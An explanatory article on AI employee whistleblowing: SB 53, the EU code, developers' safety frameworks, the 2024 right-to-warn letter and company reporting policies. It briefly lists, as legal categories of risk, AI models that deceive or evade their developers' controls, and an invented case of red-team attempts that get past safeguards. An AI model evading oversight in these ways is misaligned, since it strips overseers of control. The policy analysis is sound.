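# Employee whistleblowing as a check on inadequate AI safeguards

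## Who decides that a safeguard is good enough, and where an employee's report comes in

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of illegal or dangerous conduct in an organisation by someone who works or used to work there. It has become an issue in artificial intelligence because a small group of companies, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable AI models and largely decide for themselves whether each one is safe enough to release. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help an amateur make a weapon. The company that built the model tests for that ability, chooses the protections and judges whether they work. Outsiders normally read a summary of the results, while the employees who ran the tests know the results themselves and may know who objected.

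Governments have begun to regulate this process. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them, and it protects certain employees who report a danger. The European Union's AI Act, which a code of practice explains in more detail, imposes similar duties. Neither regime requires an official to review and approve a model's safeguards before its release.

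### Safety frameworks and the people who apply them

A developer sets out its procedures in a safety framework, a published document listing the abilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Lawmakers in California and elsewhere then built on these frameworks.

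A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, mentions sandboxing (running a model in a sealed computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Safeguards are adequate if they reduce the risk enough for the company to use or release the model.

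OpenAI defines the capability tiers for its own models and decides which tier each model belongs in. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. It sorts biological and chemical ability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond what a search engine would, or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. Automated tests give a first indication of the tier, but the final determination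 is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The company judges the safeguards in the same way. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable. It gives no figure for "acceptable" or "sufficiently". The company chooses whether outside experts contribute. In November 2026 it let four organisations examine its models and monitoring from the inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

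OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document that the company has kept alongside the newer one, describes the steps of the decision in more detail. Staff first send a report on what the model can do to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Staff also write a report on the safeguards, covering each way severe harm could come about, the measures against it, how well those measures work, and the remaining risk. The company itself chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score counts as a pass. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

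Two further provisions allow the standard to change. The Safety Advisory Group takes into account how much risk other companies' models already create. And if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own, so long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. There is a reasonable case for this, since one company's caution achieves less when a competitor sells the same ability. But these provisions also mean that nobody can work out from the document how strong a safeguard has to be. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the company's general approach to preventing misuse was fine but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

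In 2026, OpenAI itself judged that one of its models had crossed its highest risk threshold, specified the safeguards and decided on the release. Its 2025 framework committed it to halt development of any model with "Critical" cyberattack ability, the higher of two thresholds, until it had specified safeguards to match. In late July, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team that assessed the gravest risks and divided its work among other teams. In August, suspecting that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had crossed the threshold and described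 stronger safeguards for its release. By this account, the company took care, pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

AI developers have no established engineering standard to rely on. In aviation and nuclear power, companies use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to argue that a design is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),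 they did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have.

### What the law requires of developers

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on the most powerful AI models. Its successor, SB 53, is much narrower. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability.

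SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the law, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with expert-level help from the model. The company may redact trade secrets and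 security details, but must describe what it removed and why.

Frontier developers of any size must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers only four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

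No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that breaks these rules or fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover.

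SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't define adequacy, set a maximum failure rate or a minimum amount of testing, or require any official to agree that the mitigations are adequate. A company with a modest framework would seem to comply if it covered the ten subjects and kept its promises. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

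Which document binds the company also matters. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, but much of the detail on how it tests and approves safeguards is in its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the older document may not be enforceable under SB 53, though a lawyer could argue that it is, because the statute defines a framework broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk.

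The European rules apply to more models and regulate the process more closely. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-testing organisation METR, the AI Act's safety duties generally cover any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it; Meta declined and has to prove compliance by other means. Signatories must assess and manage risks from their models, bring in independent evaluators for most new ones, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The European Commission's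 enforcement powers date from August 2026.

The code is more demanding than SB 53 about how a company reaches its decision. For instance, it recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. But the company still makes the initial decision. Under OpenAI's European framework, the company determines which remaining risks to accept, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the process.

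### An invented case

The following case is invented, including its figures. A large frontier developer in California has a framework under which a model past its biological-weapons threshold ships only with safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the risk. A new model crosses the threshold. The company's testers make 400 attempts to get help with a weapon past the safeguards, and 12 of them, or 3%, produce a harmful answer. One tester thinks that is far too many. Managers ship the model. What the company does besides that differs in three variants:

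- Variant A: the company publishes the 3% and calls it sufficient.
- Variant B: the company skipped a second round of testing that its framework promised.
- Variant C: the company publishes that no attempt succeeded.

Two competent people could look at the same test log and disagree about whether 3% is good enough. With 400 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.7% and 5.2%. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of getting at least one, which supports the tester. Her managers could reply that monitoring would shut down the account long before the fiftieth attempt, and that one harmful answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. Such replies are also legitimate under real frameworks. OpenAI, for example, counts monitoring and limiting access to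 trusted users as protection alongside a model's refusals.

The developer's legal position depends on the variant. In variant A, it has disclosed the figure, and a harmful answer in a test is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The tester could argue that 3% does not "sufficiently reduce" the risk and that the company has therefore broken its framework, but the framework sets no number, so it would be her opinion against her managers'. In variant B, the company broke a specific promise, which violates SB 53 whether or not the safeguards were adequate. In variant C, the company made a false statement about a catastrophic risk, and its defence would depend on whether the people behind the statement could reasonably have believed it.

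The variants also differ in what outsiders can see. In variant A, any biologist or journalist can read the 3% figure and criticise it. In variant B, a summary may not show the missing test round. In variant C, a reader of the company's report cannot tell this model from one whose safeguards held. An employee's report adds the most in B and C, because it supplies a fact that the public record lacks.

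### Routes for a report, and the risk in making one

Someone in the tester's position can take her concern to the company, to an authority or to the public. Internal disclosure is a report within the company to a manager, a compliance office or an anonymous channel. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about the *Preparedness Framework* through an internal policy. Staff can also request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. External disclosure is a report to an authority, such as California's Attorney General or the European AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers. Public disclosure means going to the press or publishing the information oneself.

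An internal report is the quickest way to correct an honest mistake, but it leaves the matter with the people who made the decision. An authority may be able to demand documents. A newspaper can create pressure but may also spread details of how to defeat the safeguards. Legal protection tends to be weakest for public disclosure, and SB 53's special provisions for AI employees do not list the press as a recipient. Kodama and Chen suggest that staff consult a lawyer before reporting, even internally.

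The main danger for the employee is retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making a report. The EU code's commitment against retaliation, as Kodama and Chen quote it, also covers legal action, negative evaluations and creating a hostile work environment.

In the United States the danger is greater because most employees work "at will", meaning an employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or without giving one. Every state except Montana follows this rule. A contract or union agreement can override it. Without one, an employee depends mainly on exceptions, most of them in statutes that forbid dismissal on particular grounds such as race or religion. Whistleblower laws also forbid employers to punish employees for certain reports, called protected disclosures. If the tester objects to the 3% and loses her job a month later, her claim will generally depend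 on whether a statute covers what she reported and the person she reported it to, and in some cases on whether it covers her job.

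## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the contracts it objected to

Laws against retaliation help employees who have already spoken out, but a contract can silence them earlier, by making them promise secrecy when they join a company or by attaching a financial penalty to criticism when they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit papers included such a penalty. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling on AI companies to drop such terms and give staff safe ways to report danger.

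### From hiring papers to exit papers

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to share the company's confidential information with outsiders. Few people turn down a job over this paperwork. Companies have a legitimate reason to require it, because they need to protect trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because others do not know it, such as a method of training a model. But technology companies often draft these agreements very broadly, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers. Some do so out of caution rather than to hide anything, but the broad wording still deters whistleblowers.

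Some companies add a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement still allows a former employee to tell a newspaper that she thinks the company is reckless, as long as she reveals nothing secret, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids this even if she relies only on public facts.

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. Staff of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so when they resign, the company may still be able to take away much of what they have earned. It can present a new agreement and threaten to cancel the vested equity unless they sign. Unlike severance pay, which offers extra money in return for a promise, this threatens to take back pay for work already done.

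It is often unclear whether such promises are binding. American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. An employee may not find out whether a court will enforce her agreement until the company sues her. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can also lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

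In the invented case, the tester would meet this condition and could use the exemption if the company skipped the promised tests, because that violates SB 53. If the company published the 3% and called it sufficient, she would first have to argue that releasing the model broke some law. In 2024, before SB 53 existed, she would have struggled in either situation.

Doubt alone may keep people quiet. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached their confidentiality agreement. Another expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The quotations don't show how common these views are.

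### Kokotajlo's refusal and the complaint to the SEC

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024, he refused to sign terms that would have barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even over publicly known facts. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

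After the press reported the terms, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage, while Wilson and colleagues credit the people who signed the open letter, including Kokotajlo. The timing supports the first explanation, since The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* places the scandal in May, before the letter appeared. No court or regulator forced the change, and LawAI points out that the law that allowed OpenAI to make such demands did not change. The episode also depended on Kokotajlo's willingness to risk a fortune. Colleagues who accepted the terms had good reason to stay silent about it, so his case does not show how many did.

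In July 2024, OpenAI employees took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI:

- imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses;
- made employees waive the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers;
- required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

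The employees relied chiefly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to prevent anyone from reporting possible violations to the agency. The SEC can pay a person whose original information leads to successful enforcement, so a company that makes its staff waive that payment removes one of the main reasons to come forward.

The employees had no AI regulator to go to, so they went to a financial regulator and had to describe a safety problem as a financial one. They argued that a company that breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors, which is a form of securities fraud. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that had promised nothing about safety could build dangerous models without misleading any investor, and its staff would have no protection for reporting the danger.

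According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. A few months later, it published its internal reporting policy. The SEC complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

### The letter and its four demands

Seven people signed the letter by name. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked at Google DeepMind and was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter is better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry, because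 eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about what their models could do and about "the adequacy of their protective measures", but had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share this information with governments. Until governments oversee them effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements let those employees complain only to the company itself.

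The letter's signatories added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model its own tests have shown to be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who reports this to the government has no protection under California's general whistleblower statute unless the release broke a law or regulation. SB 53 has since extended protection to some reports of this kind.

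The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for present and past staff to take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body with relevant expertise.
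3. It will support open criticism, and let present and past staff take their concerns to the public as well, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
4. It will not retaliate against present or past staff who publicly share confidential information about risks once other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

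### Trade secrets, security, false alarms and existing channels

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did eventually support SB 53. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them.

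Wilson and colleagues answer that a finding of danger is not necessarily a trade secret, and that an employee who needs secrets to prove her point can give them only to the authorities. They also know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. The tester in the hypothetical case could report that 12 of 400 attempts succeeded without describing how the company's filters work. But if her managers replied that monitoring would catch a persistent attacker, she might have to explain how the monitoring works to show that it would not. Outside evaluators have already had this problem. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, a person familiar with past dealings between laboratories and evaluators said that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap can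 lead to arguments and redactions.

An employee who publishes details of a dangerous AI capability may also help criminals or a foreign power reproduce it. LawAI suggests a formal government channel that can handle sensitive material safely. That would address the risk for reports to the authorities, but the signatories also wanted protection for public disclosures, where the only safeguard they could offer was the employee's own restraint.

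Employees can also be wrong. People disagree about the risks of frontier AI, and someone who sees one alarming test may not know what protections another team has built. The signatories' proposal handles this reasonably well, because an independent body with relevant expertise could examine a concern before it reached the newspapers. James Ball, the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, has worked extensively with whistleblowers and says they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel before approaching the media. This is one reporter's experience, but it fits the SEC's figures for 2021, when 75% of people behind successful cases had reported internally first.

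OpenAI could point to two existing channels, but neither included an independent body that employees could reach directly, as the signatories had asked. It had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. A week before the letter, it had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee. Both channels led back to the company whose decisions the employee might be questioning.

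### Non-disparagement terms since 2024

OpenAI has dropped the exit terms that Kokotajlo refused. Google kept similar terms in Britain, where some DeepMind researchers' employment contracts barred them from ever criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause in 2024. He has said that he challenged it in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. In October he resigned over Google's military work and posted the clause online, noting that it made no exception for protected disclosures. On the same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned over military work, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google.

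Current staff then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. On 30 October an executive told them Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later the company said it had removed the restriction on former employees from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and staff have asked Google to delete the clause from those too, NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported.

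British law already voids any contract term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. One DeepMind employee concluded, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." A lawyer might call such a clause leftover boilerplate. Either way, a researcher who has read the clause but not the statute will probably keep quiet. An executive's assurance protects employees less than an amended contract would.

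Meta has gone further and enforced such a term. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Arbitration is a private procedure that replaces a court case. Her book was not about AI safeguards, but AI researchers at Meta can infer that the company might take similar action if they criticized it publicly.

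Anthropic's published policy covers retaliation for internal reports that the company has broken its own framework, not what former staff may say in public. xAI keeps its policy private. In *Survey Responses* (2025), a set of companies' answers collected by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI developers' safety practices, xAI explained that the policy applies only to its own employees.

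### Anonymous channels and who runs them

Of the five developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own policies on reporting AI risks by January 2026, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) cites general codes of conduct for Google and Meta, and a hotline for Meta. Google says that DeepMind staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. Neither Google nor Meta answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

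The two published policies differ in scope. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) is 13 pages long and covers almost any kind of wrongdoing. Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its original safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to unreleased documents, as AIWI explains in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
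|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Integrity Line, which allows anonymous two-way messages | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside tool |
| Who handles a safety report | The Compliance team with subject experts, who may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer |
| Contractors and former staff | Contractors everywhere; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners |
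| Breach of the safety framework | An AI safety concern, or misconduct if someone intentionally broke a policy | The sole subject of the policy |

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymity, but the signatories wanted a process whose anonymity staff could verify. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify employees, but they cannot check this. The letter also proposed that reports go directly to the board, a regulator and an independent expert body, and neither company's process does this. At Anthropic, a report goes to the executive in charge of the framework that the employee believes the company has broken. He knows the framework and can fix the problem, but he may also have approved the decision. Complaints about him go to the president instead, which removes only the most obvious conflict of interest.

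OpenAI handles disputes about safeguards differently from reports of ordinary misconduct. It investigates misconduct through documents and interviews, and it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It treats a worry about "insufficient mitigations" as an AI safety concern, which gets a review that OpenAI explicitly does not consider a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. They may end the review by concluding that the company made a business or policy decision "with appropriate stakeholder involvement." Compliance promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but the policy sets no deadline.

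If the tester objected to the 3%, the reviewers could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group had seen the figure and close the matter without deciding whether 3% was low enough. OpenAI has a fair reason for this design, because specialists may disagree in good faith and a compliance officer cannot easily overrule them. But it means the channel can catch cases where decision-makers never saw a figure and will rarely catch cases where they misjudged one. If the company had skipped promised tests, the tester's report could fall under either procedure, depending on whether someone had skipped them intentionally, which she might have no way of knowing.

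AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's earlier, three-page policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI praised the new category for AI safety concerns and the larger role for the Compliance team. Under the 2024 version, the Legal team, whose duty is to defend the company, was heavily involved. AIWI also credited OpenAI with clear deadlines, but did not mention that these appear in the part of the policy on misconduct.

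AIWI thinks the remaining gaps concern power more than procedure. The policy does not establish that the promise against retaliation binds the company beyond what statutes already require, and most American staff work at will. It does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives, and it gives employees who disagree with an outcome no appeal or direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI also found that the policy lacked several steps SB 53 requires of internal channels. It based this preliminary assessment on the document alone and acknowledged that OpenAI may do more in practice. AIWI is a campaigning organisation, and its leader, Karl Koch, co-wrote both Wilson and colleagues' paper and Sayidali and colleagues' article, so these sources are less independent of one another than they may look.

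No developer regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders can judge only the wording of the companies' policies. AIWI calls publishing this information "Level 2" transparency and considers it stronger evidence than any policy. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting channel through internal and external reviews, and has informally given METR some information about how the channel is used.

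The wording may reassure employees more than it should. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The figure comes from finance, and it probably overstates the danger of reporting internally, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential report to an agency if it never learns of the report. Still, AIWI, like Kodama and Chen, advises insiders with a serious concern to see a lawyer before using any company channel.

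AIWI's Third Opinion service is close to the independent expert body that the signatories wanted. It lets insiders anonymously ask outside specialists questions without revealing confidential information. The service could help the tester learn whether other experts would worry about a 3% failure rate, but companies have no duty to respond to the specialists' views.

### Speaking to the public

OpenAI now tells staff that they may report to any competent authority, including Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, without notifying the company, and that it will protect them from retaliation if they report in good faith. This wording is an improvement, because Wilson and colleagues had complained in 2025 that OpenAI's assurances seemed to leave out Congress and did not clearly rule out punishment.

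OpenAI's list of outside authorities does not include journalists, and the policy gives "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. An employee may criticise the company in general terms, but she risks dismissal if she supports the criticism with internal test results.

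OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made that boundary harder to judge. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and one of them says it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

The signatories' most ambitious demand, protection for people who publish confidential information as a last resort, has made the least progress. Even Wilson and colleagues, who want a federal law to protect AI employees, would let them share trade secrets only with oversight bodies and keep public disclosure illegal. OpenAI's policy comes closest to the demand in its appendix for the European Union, where the company acknowledges that the law may protect a disclosure to the media if an earlier report did not lead to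 appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. European legislators set those conditions, and OpenAI has not extended the protection to its staff in California.

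## What employees may report under California's SB 53

California has done part of what the signatories asked for. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers to the authorities or inside the company, but it does not explicitly protect those who go to the press. What an employee may report depends on her job and on whether her employer has broken the law.

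Any employee may report a breach of the law under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute. SB 53 placed new duties on AI developers, so their staff can now report more kinds of breaches. It also added section 1107.1, which lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law.

### Reporting a breach of the law

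Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports information to a government agency, or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law. Before 2026 this gave AI staff little help, because few laws governed the safety of AI models. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In a report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the panel observed that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol might clearly create a risk without violating any existing law.

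SB 53 makes such a release unlawful for large frontier developers, because they must now follow the frameworks they publish. Any employee can report that breach or another breach of SB 53, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident in time. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting process, and any employee can report a company that has not done so.

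These reports need no minimum level of harm, so an employee who finds that the company skipped a promised test does not have to show that anyone could have died as a result. Section 1107.1 also expressly preserves the right of staff "who are not covered employees" to report violations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can for the first time correct what a company publishes about its safety framework, but only in reports to the authorities.

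A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish or follow a framework. If it skips a test that it voluntarily promised to run, it does not breach SB 53 unless it also misleads people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Who may report a danger

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code defines these incidents as the same four kinds that companies must report to the state, except that theft of or tampering with a model's weights also counts if it causes only damage to or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this difference could matter a great deal, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk that a thief will copy the weights and cause a financial loss. On that reading, covered employees could make up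 a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. A narrow reading might include only the safety team, or only its specialists in catastrophic risk. The institute expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but thinks a court may have to decide. SB 53 states that its provisions "shall be liberally construed", which favours the broader reading.

The definition depends on what an employee is responsible for, regardless of what she knows. An engineer who builds a product on top of the model might read and understand the safety team's results and still fall outside the definition. The restriction makes some sense because the people responsible for a risk can usually judge it best and will probably make better-informed reports. But the company assigns those responsibilities, so it has some influence over which employees the law protects.

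Neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 protects contractors. This is a large gap, because AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Staff of an outside testing organisation would find that harder to argue, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from taking a finding to a regulator. The outsiders OpenAI invited to examine its models in November 2026 therefore have weaker legal protection than OpenAI's own testers.

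The definition does not mention former employees either. Six of the seven people who signed the right-to-warn letter by name had already left their companies.

SB 53 also restricts some of the contracts that the signatories objected to. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that section 1107.1 protects. The rule does not stop a company from forbidding public criticism by contract.

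### What counts as a catastrophic risk

To report a danger, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

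- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so an employee can report a risk before release. For whistleblowers, it also applies to any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This includes a frontier developer's models that fall below the computing threshold.

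An employee who misjudges a danger can keep her protection under SB 53 if the information she had gave her good grounds for concern, but a mere hunch is not enough. The Institute for Law & AI describes this standard, "reasonable cause to believe", as one that generally favours whistleblowers and matches existing California law. SB 53 lets covered employees use the anonymous internal process if they believe in good faith that a danger exists. But if the company identifies and punishes an employee who made such a report, she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under section 1107.1.

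Reasonable cause is harder to establish because the danger is difficult to measure. SB 53 sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 10,000 people, while another is almost certain to contribute to an attack that would kill 40. The expected toll is 10 deaths for the first and about 40 for the second. Yet the second attack is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and the first counts only if a court considers a one-in-a-thousand chance "material". Safety staff can seldom estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten.

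### Dangers outside the definition

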